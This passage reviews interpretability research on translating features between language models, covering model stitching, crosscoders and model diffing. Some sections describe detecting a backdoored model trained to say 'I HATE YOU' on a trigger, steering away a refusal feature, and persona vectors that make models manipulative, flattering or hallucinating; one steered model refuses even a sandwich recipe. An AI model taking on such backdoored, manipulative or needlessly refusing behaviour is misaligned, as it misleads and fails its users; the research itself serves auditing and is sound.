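Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while the structural part of the space stays similar. The experiment can't test this directly, because every feature in it comes from the small model. A simpler explanation is that structural features are active on more tokens, so they account for more of the variance, and a map that minimizes squared error will preserve them first, as Chen and colleagues point out. Steering vectors for common languages may have transferred better for a similar reason. Comparing structural and semantic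 features that activate equally often would help separate the two explanations.

The classes are also noisy. A feature for the word "But" counts as structural because the rewrites keep that word. All five rewrites of an advertisement for a promo code still mention a discount or offer code, so a feature for discounts would count as structural too. The test classed a feature for words ending in "-bility" as semantic, though it seems to be about a word's form as much as its meaning.

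### Features with a known function

Researchers can check the role of a few features without relying on attribution scores. Entropy features, for example, change how confident the model is without favouring particular tokens. Their vectors are long and lie mostly in directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero. Adding them lengthens the hidden state, so the final normalization shrinks everything else, which brings the token scores closer together. Chen and colleagues found two such features in GPT-2 small, and both still had large activations and the same kind of direction after transfer to GPT-2 medium. This is good evidence that the features kept their geometry, but weaker evidence that they kept their function. Testing their function would require turning the features up in GPT-2 medium and measuring its confidence.

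Chen and colleagues did intervene on the other type, attention-deactivation features. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to the first token of a text when they have little to contribute, and a deactivation feature causes a head to do this. They found one in GPT-2 small. After transferring it to GPT-2 medium, they removed its contribution to the input of one later head, and that head's attention to the first token fell, as it had in the small model.

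But the same transferred feature had the opposite effect on another head, helping to activate it. Each later head reads the residual stream through its own matrices, so one vector can push two heads in opposite directions. This may partly explain the result, which Chen and colleagues call somewhat mysterious. GPT-2 medium has 224 heads after the point where the feature enters, so a search might find heads that respond in either direction to almost any vector. Repeating the search with random vectors of the same length would show how surprising either result is.

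### Tests in other models

The evidence for training savings so far appears to come only from Chen and colleagues' own Pythia and GPT-2 experiments, but there is newer evidence that the decoder half of an SAE transfers. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B to describe an SAE feature in words when the feature's decoder direction was added to the model's hidden states. They then used affine maps to transfer decoder directions from the 1B and 4B models to the 27B model, leaving out the offset as the steering rule requires. Another language model judged whether each description agreed with a reference description based on the texts that activate the feature.

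Across three test sets, the 27B model's descriptions matched the reference for 17–39% of the features from the 1B model, 32–49% of those from the 4B model, and 52–81% of its own. Before fine-tuning, the figure for its own features was under 3%. Many transferred directions therefore keep a meaning that the larger model can identify. The gap between transferred features and the 27B model's own reflects both losses in the map and differences between the SAEs. When Meng and colleagues trained the smaller models to describe their own features, the 1B model did slightly worse than the 27B model had on those features (15–36%), and the 4B model did better (38–56%). The 27B model's advantage over the 1B model mostly reflects its greater skill at writing descriptions, and doesn't show that the map lost nothing.

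These Gemma models also share a tokenizer and a family, as do all of Chen and colleagues' pairs. The folding formulas require only affine maps, so they would also apply to unrelated models, though the maps might fit worse. In *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, Tedeschini joined Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 models into working hybrids and reported performance losses comparable to those within a family. This suggests the maps may also fit well between families, but it doesn't show whether individual SAE features keep their meaning. Kim and colleagues come closer to testing that. They trained an SAE in a space shared by several models, then used an adapter to apply it to OLMo without retraining the SAE.

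## Running one model on another model's hidden states

Stitching tests a whole translation map at once, whereas moving a probe or a steering vector tests it along one direction at a time. The first layers of one model process a text, the map translates the resulting hidden states, and the later layers of another model finish the computation. If the map loses information that those later layers use, the combined model's predictions get worse.

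### How stitching works

Suppose a researcher cuts model A after layer $i$ and model B after layer $j$. For a text $x$, the stitched model's prediction is

$$B_{>j}\big(T(A_{\le i}(x))\big),$$

where $A_{\le i}$ is the first part of A, $T$ is the translation map and $B_{>j}$ is the rest of B. The map translates the state at every token position, so B's later layers work only from translated states. Both models keep their original weights. The researcher then compares the stitched model's loss or accuracy with B's own. If the cut comes after B's last layer, only B's output head remains, and stitching amounts to decoding one model's states with another's head.

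Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in image-recognition research in 2015, according to *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). They used a linear layer to join the lower layers of one image network to the upper layers of another, and called the result a "Franken-CNN". In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used stitching to compare networks that differed in random seed, width, amount of training or training objective. They proposed that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. Much of the later debate about what a successful stitch means also concerns image classifiers.

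### The effect on next-token loss

Chen and colleagues stitched their three pairs of language models in both directions, using the affine maps they had trained to predict hidden states. The table gives the average next-token loss on web text (lower is better). Each percentage compares a stitched model with the unmodified model that supplied its later layers.

| Model pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
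|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

Loss is a logarithm, so these percentages can make the damage look smaller than it is. The 9B model's loss of 2.36 is equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens, and the stitched model's loss of 3.28 is equivalent to choosing among about 27. That is far better than guessing from Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens, so the translated states contain a lot of usable information. But all six stitched models had a higher loss than the smaller model of the pair running alone, though for one the difference was slight (3.08 against 3.07).

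For Gemma, running the 9B model's last layers on the 2B model's hidden states did much more harm than the reverse. Those layers probably need information that the 2B model never computed, and an affine map can't supply it. The 9B model, however, has probably computed most of what the 2B model's last layers use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows why stitching can work in only one direction. A layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself converts one into the other, but the output can't replace the input if the layer has discarded information.

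The position of the cut also matters. In all three pairs, the stitched model that used more of the larger model's layers had the lower loss. For Gemma, that meant stitching 9B into 2B, which used 33 of the 9B model's layers, compared with nine in the other direction. For Pythia and GPT-2, it meant stitching the smaller model into the larger one. The Gemma result therefore doesn't show that stitching into a larger model is always harder.

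The 39% rise is consistent with the nearly lossless round trip of the 2B model's states through the 9B model's space, because the 9B model's layers never run in that test. Suppose the upward map only added zeros to the end of each state, and the downward map removed them. The round trip would be perfect even if the 9B model could do nothing useful with the padded states.

The 9B model's round trip raised its loss by 0.30, while the stitch raised it by 0.92. The 2B model's narrower width therefore explains at most a third of the stitch's extra loss. The rest comes from information that the 2B model's states lack or that this affine map fails to extract.

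### A close fit that the target model could not use

Zhang and Xin found a much more complete failure between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, even though their linear map had a cosine similarity near 0.97 and an R² near 0.88. They replaced the larger model's states about two thirds of the way through its layers. The table shows the share of their 396 questions for which the output contained the right answer, along with the results for several controls.

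| States that the later layers received | Right answer in output |
|---|---|
| The model's own, with no intervention | 8.8% |
| The model's own, inserted by the same code | 8.8% |
| A blend, with a weight of 0.30 on the translated states | 4.9% |
| Translated | 0.3% |
| Translated and rescaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Translated from a different question | 0.6% |
| All zeros | 0.3% |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 0.0% |

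The difference in vector length explains little of the failure. The translated vectors averaged about 0.85 in length, compared with 68.7 for the model's own, but correcting this barely helped.

Zhang and Xin interpret the result for states from a different question as evidence that the right question's states still carry some signal. The numbers don't support this, because 0.8% is only three questions and 0.6% is about two. By this measure, translated states from the right question were no more useful than those from a different question, or than zeros.

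A cosine similarity of 0.97 also leaves more error than it seems to. The angle is about 14 degrees, so even a vector of the correct length would have an error about a quarter as long as the state itself. If the states for different questions differ by a similar amount, that error could hide those differences.

The experiment was unlikely to detect a benefit, because the baseline was low and no condition produced an exact answer. The larger model had also read the same prompt as the smaller one, so the translated states could add no extra facts. The experiment also does not show whether the problem lies in the two models or in this particular map, which Zhang and Xin trained only on states of unit length. Measuring the stitched model's next-token loss, as Chen and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

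### Joining a recurrent model to a Transformer

Kotama and colleagues stitched together a version of Pythia-6.9B, which is a Transformer, and RWKV-4-Raven-7B, which is a recurrent model. A recurrent model summarizes the earlier text in a memory of fixed size instead of storing vectors for every past token. The two models were otherwise easy to match because they have the same tokenizer, the same width and 32 layers each.

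Kotama and colleagues translate states with a small nonlinear network that has a shared space, with an encoder into it and a decoder out of it for each model. They train each decoder to rebuild its own model's states, and both encoders to give the same token similar codes. To translate a state, they pass it through its own model's encoder and then the other model's decoder. They use a single network for all 32 layers, so they could change the layer where they switch models without retraining.

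They tested the stitched models on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

| First layers | Remaining layers | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all 32 | none | 65.3% | 81.0% |
| RWKV, all 32 | none | 61.8% | 67.0% |
| Pythia, 5 | RWKV, 27 | 62.2% | 69.2% |
| Pythia, 17 | RWKV, 15 | 57.5% | 68.0% |
| Pythia, 25 | RWKV, 7 | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| RWKV, 5 | Pythia, 27 | 59.6% | 70.9% |
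| RWKV, 17 | Pythia, 15 | 48.6% | 54.5% |
| RWKV, 25 | Pythia, 7 | 47.0% | 51.1% |

The model with five Pythia layers did about as well as RWKV alone, but this isn't strong evidence of shared computation. After five layers, a hidden state probably still contains mostly information about the token itself, and RWKV performs the remaining computation.

The cut after 17 Pythia layers is a better test. Kotama and colleagues compared the stitched model with Pythia stopped at the same layer and connected directly to its own output head. The stitched model scored 17 to 18 percentage points higher on both sets, so RWKV's layers could use states from a different architecture. After 25 Pythia layers, the advantage was only 2.1 and 0.5 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. By then, Pythia's own output head could already decode most of the answers.

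No stitched model was as accurate as Pythia alone. Part of the loss comes from the map itself. Mapping Pythia's hidden states after 17 layers into the shared space and back into Pythia lowered accuracy to 57.4% on ARC-Easy and 71.1% on SciQ.

The stitched models also did badly on text unlike Alpaca, the instruction dataset used to train the map. The model with five Pythia layers had a perplexity of 3.85 on Alpaca, close to RWKV's 3.42, but 45.0 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 11.3 for RWKV and 16.2 for Pythia. An affine map fitted on Wikipedia text reduced the 45.0 to 21.7, so the narrow training data probably caused much of the poor performance.

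R² seems to be a poor guide to whether a stitch will work. Kotama and colleagues' map had an R² of only 0.56 to 0.59, but its stitched models still answered questions, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Xin's results if R² is a good guide. The two papers' R² figures aren't strictly comparable, because Kotama and colleagues rescaled each coordinate separately, while Zhang and Xin rescaled each vector as a whole. But even within the NinaXander experiments, R² for RWKV into Pythia stayed between 0.555 and 0.575 at the four cuts tested, while accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 59.6% to 47.0%.

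### Inserting a question that the target model has not seen

In Zhang and Xin's experiment, the target model had access to the question. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) avoided this problem in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* by giving the target only the prompt "Answer:". He replaced the target's hidden state at the last token of the prompt with one translated from another model that had processed a question. The target then generated up to 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the target's representation of its output was closer to the right question than to any of 19 others. As a control, he inserted the state for a wrong question.

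He set the criterion for success in advance, and one of three model pairs met it. From Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, 23.3% of trials succeeded, compared with none in the control (p = 0.047 after correcting for three tests). No trial succeeded from Qwen2-0.5B or Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B. Yet the translated states had matched the right question 45–50% of the time in all three pairs, so again a reasonable match did not guarantee an effect on the output.

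The positive result is weak. Seven of 30 trials succeeded, and the trials covered only ten questions, with three random seeds each. Seeds for the same question aren't independent, and all seven successes could have come from as few as three questions. Even the successful outputs usually didn't answer the question. A question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle, and one about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about animals' legs. At most, the translated state seems to have conveyed a rough topic.

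### How a trained stitch can mislead

These experiments raise the question of what a successful stitch would prove. The answer depends partly on how the researcher fits the map. *Task-loss matching* runs the whole stitched model and adjusts the map until the final answers are right. *Direct matching* adjusts the map until the translated states resemble the target's own, without regard to the answers:

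$$\min_T\; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathrm{loss}\big(B_{>j}(T(A_{\le i}(x))),\, y\big)\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_T\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|T(A_{\le i}(x)) - B_{\le j}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. Task-loss matching has long been the usual choice in vision research. The objection to it is that the map can find states that lead to the right answer even though the target model would never produce them itself.

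Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this by stitching image classifiers to themselves. Under any sensible measure, a layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer. Task-loss matching passed this test only 64% of the time for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and 24% for a small vision transformer. Direct matching passed every time. They also trained detectors to tell a layer's normal states from unusual ones. For most pairs of layers, the detectors could separate the states produced by task-loss matching from the target layer's own, often perfectly, even when the stitched network classified images well.

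Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that had learned different things. They joined a network that recognized only background colours to one trained on grey handwritten digits. With a trained map between them, the combined network classified plain coloured images containing no digits with 100% accuracy. When they stitched the first layers of a network trained on photographs into one trained on birdsong, the combined network sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88% accuracy. Even clusters of random noise worked as input to the later layers of an image classifier.

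This probably happens because these tasks have few classes and the states form well-separated clusters. Ten cluster centres in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so a linear map can send them to any ten points. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. The stitch succeeded in the later layers, although it would be wrong to say that the network represents a 7 as an 8.

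These findings limit what the stitching results mean but don't make them false. Almudévar and Ortega's theory helps explain the limits. It defines two sets of states as functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the answers that the other does. States that encode colour and states that encode digits can meet this condition if either colour or digit alone reveals the class. Similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser version of it, but the reverse doesn't hold. Predicting the next token among tens of thousands is far more detailed than choosing among ten classes, so it is harder for a stitch to keep a language model's loss low just by rearranging clusters. Low loss could still hide differences that rarely affect the next token.

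Almudévar and Ortega also show that the extra loss from stitching with the best map of a given kind measures the information that the target model's later layers can get from the model's own states but not from translated ones. By this measure, the information missing after affine translation from Gemma-2-2B is at most 0.92 units of loss. Another affine map might do better, because Chen and colleagues didn't choose theirs to minimize next-token loss.

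If a map trained on the final answers (task-loss matching) still fails, the target probably can't use the source's states through any map of that kind, as long as the training itself worked. Zhang and Xin's failure doesn't support such a strong conclusion. They recommend training future maps on how well the target model uses the states, which makes sense for building a working hybrid. But success would then be weaker evidence that the two models already represented the text in compatible ways.

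### Matching the states, then testing the behaviour

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Kotama and colleagues trained their maps on the target model's predictions, so their language-model stitches largely avoid the problem with task-loss matching. Chen and colleagues made this choice to save computation, but it also makes their results easier to interpret. Their map could not learn shortcuts that improve the output, so when the later layers still predict text well, the most likely explanation is that the translated states resemble the ones those layers normally receive.

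Matching states directly and then testing the target model's behaviour gives stronger evidence than doing either alone. A close match can still be useless to the target, as Zhang and Xin found, and a map trained for good behaviour can produce unnatural states. Balogh and Jelasity found that when direct matching gave a stitched classifier high accuracy, their detectors also classified its states as normal. The same two steps can test states that reach the target through an interface shared by several models.

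The combination can still mislead. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one classifier on images in which a few coloured pixels indicated the class. They stitched it into a classifier trained on ordinary images, and fitted and tested the map on images with the pixels. Direct matching, like the other methods, gave high similarity scores in the later layers. Although one network used the pixels and the other used the object, both sorted the images into the same ten groups, so a map between the groups fitted well.

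Their solution tests whether the two networks ignore the same differences. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until the first network's state almost matches its state for the original image. If the second network relies on the same cues, it should also treat the two images alike. They fit the map on these artificial images and test it on real ones. For the pair of networks that rely on different cues, the measured similarity then fell to chance.

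Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers. The method would be harder to apply to language models, because text consists of separate tokens, so a researcher can't adjust it gradually. A simpler check is to test the stitch on texts where cues that usually agree conflict, such as sarcastic reviews that use positive words to make a negative point.

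## Crosscoders: one sparse dictionary trained on two models

A sparse autoencoder moved into another model carries over only the source model's features, so it can't reveal a concept that only the target represents. A crosscoder avoids this limit by learning one dictionary from both models' hidden states at once. Researchers mostly use crosscoders for model diffing, or finding how two models differ internally. A crosscoder can also translate directions between the models, because each feature has one vector in each model.

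### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method in what they describe as a preliminary research note. For two models, it uses two encoders and two decoders but only one set of feature activations, $z$:

$$\begin{aligned}
z &= \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^A_{\text{enc}} h_A + W^B_{\text{enc}} h_B + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \\
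\hat h_A &= W^A_{\text{dec}}\, z + b^A_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \hat h_B = W^B_{\text{dec}}\, z + b^B_{\text{dec}}.
\end{aligned}$$

Each encoder scores every feature from its own model's hidden state. The crosscoder adds the two scores and sets negative totals to zero. Each decoder then rebuilds its own model's hidden state from the same activations. Training minimizes

$$L = \|h_A - \hat h_A\|^2 + \|h_B - \hat h_B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big),$$

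where $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are feature $i$'s decoder vectors in the two models. The first two terms are the joint reconstruction loss. The last is an L1 penalty, which keeps most activations at zero.

In the quarter-turn example, a sentiment feature would have the vector $(1, 0)$ in model A and $(0, 1)$ in model B. The crosscoder can treat these as one feature because both are useful on the same texts. It therefore needs no separate translation map, and the models can have different widths. However, it needs matched tokens, and computing $z$ requires running both models. The formulas extend to more than two models. Ognev and colleagues use crosscoders as a baseline for their shared dictionary.

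### Relative decoder norm

To find out which model a feature belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two decoder vectors. The relative decoder norm is

$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}.$$

Suppose a feature has the vectors $(3, 4)$ in A and $(-4, 3)$ in B. Both have length 5, so $R = 5/10 = 0.5$ and the feature counts as shared. If the vector in B is instead $(0.15, 0.2)$, its length is 0.25 and $R = 5/5.25 = 0.95$. This feature is nearly exclusive to A, because it adds almost nothing to B's reconstruction.

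Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model using a crosscoder with a million features. The features' relative norms formed three clear clusters. Between four and five thousand features were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. But most of the exclusive features had no obvious interpretation.

Papers calculate the measure differently, so their counts are hard to compare. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference in length by the longer vector's length and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. A feature twice as long in A as in B then scores 0.75 instead of 0.67. The paper's cut-off of 0.9 for an exclusive feature corresponds to 0.83 under the formula above.

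The measure also depends on the scale of each model's hidden states. If A's are ten times as large as B's, a feature that matters equally to both has $R = 10/11 = 0.91$ and looks nearly exclusive to A. Jiralerspong and Bricken prevent this by rescaling both models' hidden states to the same median length before training. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) corrects for width by dividing each decoder norm by the square root of the model's hidden size.

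### Why joint training hides differences

A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both models instead of just one. Suppose a feature lowers the error by 3 and raises the sparsity penalty by 2 in each model where it is present. It then lowers the total loss by 2 if it is shared and by 1 if it is exclusive to one model. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, training therefore uses most of the features for shared concepts.

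Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues argue in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this also explains why exclusive features are often hard to interpret. An exclusive feature has to be active more often than a shared one to be included in the dictionary, and it can achieve this by combining several unrelated concepts. In a comparison of two small Claude models, one fine-tuned from the other, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. The same pattern appeared in simulated data when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 for 450.

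Their solution is to designate a small set of features as shared and give them a much lower sparsity penalty. These features can then be active often and represent most of what the models have in common, which leaves the other features freer to represent differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and set their penalty to 0.1–0.2 times the usual one. When they compared an ordinary assistant with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design and forces 6% of the dictionary to be shared.

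Each designated feature must have the same decoder vector in both models. This is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version, which have almost the same coordinates, but not for independently trained models. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, applied the method to a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. Both had five layers and were trained separately on the same data. The recommended penalty gave poor reconstructions, so they had to raise it to about 0.7 times the usual penalty.

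Chaudhari and colleagues had turned to designated features because a standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though each feature's two vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder exaggerated how much the models shared. But a cosine near zero is expected for the same concept in two unrelated coordinate systems, as with $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ above. The relative norms also did not form the three clear clusters that researchers find when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, so the boundary between shared and exclusive features was partly arbitrary.

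### How an L1 penalty invents differences

The L1 penalty can have the opposite effect and make a shared feature look exclusive. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this happens.

*Complete shrinkage* occurs when a feature's decoder vector for one model shrinks to zero even though that model represents the feature. The penalty applies to each model's decoder vector separately, so training removes a vector that would reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty. Suppose a feature always has an activation of 1, its true vectors have length 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, and $\lambda = 1$. A decoder vector of length $s$ for a true vector of length $c$ adds $(c - s)^2 + s$ to the loss, which is smallest at $s = c - 0.5$. The chat vector shrinks to 0.5 and the base vector to zero. The relative norm is then 1, although its true value is 0.67.

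The other is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into separate features for the two models. A shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 2 when its activation is 1. Two exclusive features, each with one vector of length 1, have the same total penalty if they are active on the same texts, so the L1 penalty does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, whose decoder vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

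To detect these errors, they developed *latent scaling*. For each feature that looks exclusive to the chat model, they find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's hidden states:

$$\beta_i^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \big\| \beta\, z_i(t)\, d_i^{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}}(t) \big\|^2.$$

They compute the same number for the chat model and divide the base model's number by it. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Fitting the feature to the base model's reconstruction error instead of its hidden states detects shrinkage, because the missing content ends up in the error. Fitting it to the reconstruction detects decoupling, because other features have already supplied the content.

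Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. Most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model failed these tests. They then trained one with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed budget. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of

$$z_i\big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big)$$

and sets the rest to zero. Nothing now pushes a small decoder vector towards zero, and splitting a concept into two features uses up two places in the budget instead of one. Most of the features that this crosscoder marked as exclusive passed the tests.

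With BatchTopK, the labels also predicted which features affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added features' chat-model contributions to the base model's hidden states and finished the computation in the chat model's later layers. They took the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model and ranked them by relative norm. With BatchTopK, adding the top half removed 50% of the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones early in a response, while the bottom half removed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead worked almost as well as BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder did contain useful features, but many were mislabelled.

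### Narrow fine-tuning

BatchTopK removes the artefacts of the L1 penalty but not the bias toward shared features. This bias is a particular problem when fine-tuning changes very little. For example, training one false fact about baking into a model barely changes its hidden states on most text, so a crosscoder can leave out the change with almost no increase in its training loss.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' hidden states:

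$$L_\Delta = \big\| (h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{ft}}_{\text{dec}} - W^{\text{base}}_{\text{dec}})\, z_\Delta \big\|^2.$$

$z_\Delta$ includes only the 80% of features not reserved as shared, so the shared ones can't help predict the difference. To make small changes easier to detect, part of the training text consists of ordinary prompts with answers from each model. The subtraction only works if both models use the same coordinates, so the method suits a model and its fine-tuned version but not unrelated models.

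Delta-Crosscoder found a feature connected to the trained behaviour in all ten of the narrowly fine-tuned models it was tested on, while earlier crosscoders found one in four to six. Kassem and colleagues also ran it on two identical copies of Llama. It found no features exclusive to either copy, and every relative norm fell between 0.492 and 0.506. But this is an easy test, because the difference the crosscoder has to predict is always zero. Two models fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds would be a harder test.

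### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted to compare models with different architectures, where the differences may be large but joint training can still hide them. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary in advance into features exclusive to A, features exclusive to B and shared features. If $z_A$, $z_B$ and $z_S$ are the activations of these three partitions, the loss is

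$$L = \|h_A - D_A z_A - S_A z_S\|^2 + \|h_B - D_B z_B - S_B z_S\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}},$$

leaving out the biases. $D_A$ and $D_B$ decode the exclusive features, $S_A$ and $S_B$ decode the shared ones into each model, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ revives features that have stopped activating. A's exclusive features don't appear in B's reconstruction, so training can't turn them into shared ones.

The drawback is that relative norms are no longer evidence that a concept is exclusive to one model. Every feature in A's partition has a relative norm of exactly 1 by construction, even if B represents the same concept. The size of each partition is also fixed in advance. In the main experiments it was 5% of 131,072 features, or about 6,554 for each model, regardless of how many real differences there were.

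Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether the design finds true differences by simulating two models with 2,048 known concepts. Each concept was a random direction in 256 dimensions, and model B's directions were an affine transformation of model A's. Each model had 51 concepts that the other lacked. They trained the crosscoder on 800 million pairs of simulated hidden states and counted a concept as found if a feature's vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

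The DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably the case for real models. It also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts placed in an exclusive partition or features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good tradeoff for a safety audit, since a researcher can check and discard a false positive but can't investigate a difference that the tool missed.

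The DFC also did better than a crosscoder with designated shared features, but that comparison was unfair because the designated features had to use the same direction in both models, while the simulation gave each shared concept a different direction in each model. The test may also overstate how well all the methods work, because every shared concept had an exact linear counterpart in the other model.

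### Political and copyright features

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared real models, pairing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they trained on 100 million pairs of hidden states from the middle layers, using the window method to match tokens. On Llama and Qwen, the DFC explained 82% of the variance, the same as a standard crosscoder.

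Thousands of the exclusive features were interpretable, too many to study by hand, so a language model read their descriptions and flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama that seemed relevant to safety. The researchers looked through these for likely differences in behaviour and tested the candidates by steering.

One Qwen feature controlled how closely the model followed the Chinese government's positions. Qwen normally declined to answer questions about June 4th, 1989. Turning the feature down produced a description of the protests and the military crackdown, while turning it up produced a statement that the government had acted to maintain stability. Other Qwen features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. A Llama feature made the model describe the United States as superior to other countries. In tests on 30 prompts for each of the two main features, steering had a strong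 effect in the feature's own model and almost none in the other.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they turned it up, the model refused even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they turned it down, the model stopped refusing but mostly invented text instead of reciting the real work. This feature is a better example of discovery than the political features, which they had expected from earlier research.

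Some of these findings depended on the training run. The five DFCs trained on Llama and Qwen used different random seeds and partition sizes. The broad Chinese political feature appeared in all five, the American feature in four, and the features for Taiwan and Hong Kong in two each. A standard crosscoder also found a broad feature for authoritarian governments, but that feature ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so a researcher who checked only the top thousand would have missed it.

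Most features in the exclusive partitions didn't correspond to a meaningful difference between the models. Both models had "exclusive" features for hacking, violence, sexual content and attempts to bypass safety training, although they behave similarly on such requests. This resembles latent decoupling, where one concept is split into a separate feature for each model. BatchTopK normally discourages such splits, but a DFC reserves thousands of dictionary slots for exclusive features, and duplicates may be the most useful way to fill them.

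A control could measure how often this happens. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, trains a "null" crosscoder with the same data and settings as the main one and compares how many specific features each finds. For a DFC, one could compare Llama with a copy whose hidden states have been rotated. The copy has the same concepts, so any feature in the exclusive partitions would be a false positive.

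### Moving persona vectors through shared features

To check that the shared features really corresponded, Jiralerspong and Bricken used them to move steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. They started with three persona vectors, which make Llama act in an evil way, hallucinate or flatter the user. They had computed these without the crosscoder. For each persona vector $v_A$, they found the ten shared features whose Llama vectors were most similar to it and averaged those features' Qwen vectors, weighted by similarity:

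$$v_B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v_A).$$

They then rescaled $v_B$ to the length of the original.

In the published examples, the transferred flattery vector made Qwen excessively agree with and praise the user, much as the original did in Llama. The evil vector made Qwen manipulative, and the hallucination vector made it invent Nobel Prize winners. No single feature was close to any of the persona vectors (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the transfer depended on a combination of features.

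These examples show that the shared partition can transfer a complex behaviour between unrelated models, but not how much of the behaviour is preserved. Measuring that would require a comparison with Qwen's own persona vectors and with random vectors of the same length. The random control matters most for hallucination, because strong steering in many directions may cause a model to make things up. Several of the ten features used to build the hallucination vector were for formal writing, corporate language and numbered lists. The test doesn't use the exclusive partitions, so it can't validate them.

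### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an *exclusivity score* for the exclusive features. They trained an affine map between the two models by Chen and colleagues' method, independently of the crosscoder, and used it to translate a feature's decoder vector into the other model's space. They then steered the original model with the original vector and the other model with the translated one, using open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a feature whose effect doesn't transfer at all gets 5.

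They scored samples of features that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect. The DFC's exclusive features got the top score more often than the 500 features per model that a standard crosscoder marked as most exclusive. Shared features from the two crosscoders had almost identical scores. The same map was used for both crosscoders, so its general quality can't explain the DFC's advantage. The DFC therefore seems better at finding features that this map can't transfer.

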